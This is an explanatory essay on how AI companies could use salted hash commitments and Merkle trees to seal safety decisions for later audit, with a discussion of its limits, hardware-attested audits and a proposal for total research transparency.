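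Suppose the imaginary company makes three decisions in March. It attaches a different random value to each decision and runs each combination through the hash function. The codes here are invented and have four characters, while SHA-256 codes have 64.

| Decision | Random value | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A. Release Model K on 14 April: approved | 81x… | 4f1a |
| B. Waive the second approval at Halden until 30 June: approved | q7m… | 92c7 |
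| C. Use Model L inside the company: refused | 3tz… | d03e |

The company could publish all three codes, but it can combine them into one with a Merkle tree, the structure that also protects certificate logs:

1. It joins the codes for A and B, giving 4f1a92c7, and hashes the result. Suppose this gives 6be8.
2. It joins 6be8 to the code for C, giving 6be8d03e, and hashes that. Suppose this gives a15d.
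3. On 31 March it publishes only a15d, which is called the root.

A year later, the company publishes the three decisions and their random values. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the root is a15d. If somebody at the company had changed "refused" to "approved" in decision C, the code for C would no longer be d03e, so the root would be different.

The tree also lets the company open one decision without opening the others. On 1 July, when the waiver has ended, it can publish decision B with its random value and the codes 4f1a and d03e. Readers hash B with its random value to get 92c7, hash that with 4f1a to get 6be8, and hash that with d03e to get a15d. They then know that the company wrote this entry by 31 March, but learn nothing about A or C. The method works well for long records, because opening one entry out of 1,024 takes only ten extra codes.

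Someone outside the AI company has to keep a dated copy of the root, or the company could quietly replace it. In the 1990s, a firm called Surety began printing codes of this kind in The New York Times because nobody could alter every copy of the newspaper. An AI company could send its root to a regulator and several rivals, which would learn nothing from it.

### What outsiders can still work out

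The random values are essential because safety decisions are easy to guess. Without them, anyone who saw the code d03e could hash "Use Model L inside the company: approved" and the same sentence ending in "refused", then see which one matched. A release date would be almost as easy to find, because a year has at most 366 days to try. Outsiders could have used the same method to uncover shortened names in one proposal for redacting certificate logs.

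If the company adds a random 256-bit value, an outsider also has to guess that value, which has about 10^77 possibilities. Each decision needs its own value. If all three shared one, opening B would reveal it, and an outsider could start guessing A and C immediately. The company must also keep the values safe, because it can't open an entry without them. A regulator or auditor could hold a spare copy, so that the company couldn't keep an embarrassing decision sealed by claiming to have lost its random value.

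Random values do not hide when the company makes its decisions. If it publishes a new root after each decision, a rival can watch for the root that usually comes six weeks before a launch. The size of the tree can leak too, because the number of extra codes needed to open an entry shows roughly how many entries there are.

To prevent this, the company could publish a root at the end of every month for a tree with exactly 16 entries. In March, it would have three real entries and add 13 dummy entries, each with the text "No decision" and its own random value. A month with no decisions would then look the same as a month with 16, and opening any entry would take four extra codes. The company should choose a tree with more entries than it is likely to need in a month, since a second tree would reveal a busy month.

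With monthly batches, however, the company could make a decision on 1 March and rewrite the record on 30 March, before sealing it. Daily batches would reduce this problem and take little extra work, because a computer can fill and seal them automatically. If the company opened the waiver on 1 July, outsiders would still know that something had just ended, so it might wait and open several old entries together on a fixed date.

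With dummy entries, the company could also seal both "approved" and "refused" for the same decision, open whichever looked better a year later and let people assume that the other was a dummy. To prevent this, it should promise to open every entry in a batch, including the dummies, by a set date. If a detail must stay secret for longer, such as the name of a cluster, the company can seal it separately and open the rest of the entry on time.

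### False and missing entries

A seal proves only that a record has not changed since the company published the code, not that the record was true. If Anthropic had sealed its sentence about the 16 employees, the sealed record would have contained the same mistake. METR found the mistake by asking what the employees had actually answered.

A seal also does not show that the record is complete. If the imaginary company never writes down the Halden waiver, every code will still match. An auditor could look for missing decisions by comparing the sealed entries with meeting minutes, access logs and interviews with staff. Sealing would help the auditor because the company could not revise its entries before the visit.

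Computers can do part of the checking of test results. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues proposed "Attestable Audits", in which a safety test runs inside a protected part of a computer that neither the AI company nor the auditor can look into. The hardware then signs a statement linking the result to the exact model and test. They built a prototype and tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1. Such a statement would prevent a company from inventing a score or testing a different model from the one it sells. The company could still choose an easy test, and hardware cannot certify that a risk was worth accepting.

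### Total Research Transparency

Some people think relying on a few trusted readers is a mistake. A 2026 proposal called Total Research Transparency would make nearly all research at the leading AI projects public immediately, including algorithms, code, experiments and training runs. Model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret. The proposal is part of a plan in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development and verify each other's compliance.

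It would also include a public log, a database with a copy of everything that entered or left the data centres where companies develop AI. Members of the public could pay to run their own experiments in those data centres. To stop thieves from smuggling out model weights, the data centres would release only about one megabyte of data a second. A one-terabyte file could still leave in 12 days at that rate, so the limit would depend on people noticing the theft in the public log while it was in progress.

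The proposal's supporters accept that algorithms will leak. They compare it with two more secretive arrangements, and offer very rough estimates of how much would escape under each:

| Arrangement | Who can examine the evidence on safety | Share of algorithms leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency | Almost anyone | About 67% |
| Auditors work inside, and the public gets redacted reports | Auditors, and the public as far as the redactions allow | About 47% |
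| Researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send information out | Only the people inside | About 14% |

The estimates come from people who say they are not security experts and would welcome better figures. If the estimates are roughly right, relying on auditors instead of full publication would protect only another fifth of the algorithms, because researchers can remember good ideas when they leave work.

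In return, anyone could criticise a company's safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough. Supporters of the proposal think a small group of auditors may overlook a bad assumption, while the companies' own experts have a strong interest in the outcome. Governments that can consult only these people are likely to regulate badly, and the supporters fear this more than secret projects using leaked algorithms. They also think companies would have less reason to race, since rivals would immediately see any new technique. For example, many researchers want AI models to keep reasoning in words that people can read. A company might be more willing to keep using such models if it could see that no competitor was secretly working on an alternative.

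METR's experience gives some support to the first argument. A few outsiders found several weaknesses in the employee survey, and a larger group would presumably have found more. But supporters acknowledge that companies might avoid potentially embarrassing research if they couldn't hide the results. They also expect the leading companies and much of the US government to oppose the idea.

The proposal also depends heavily on the international agreement. Its main protection against leaked algorithms is to slow the invention of new ones. A company that published its algorithms today would speed up competitors that published nothing, and perhaps criminals and hostile governments too. This is a good reason not to adopt the whole proposal alone, but it doesn't justify withholding evidence that contains no algorithms. For instance, Anthropic could have published the questions and anonymous answers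 from its survey without helping anyone build a model.
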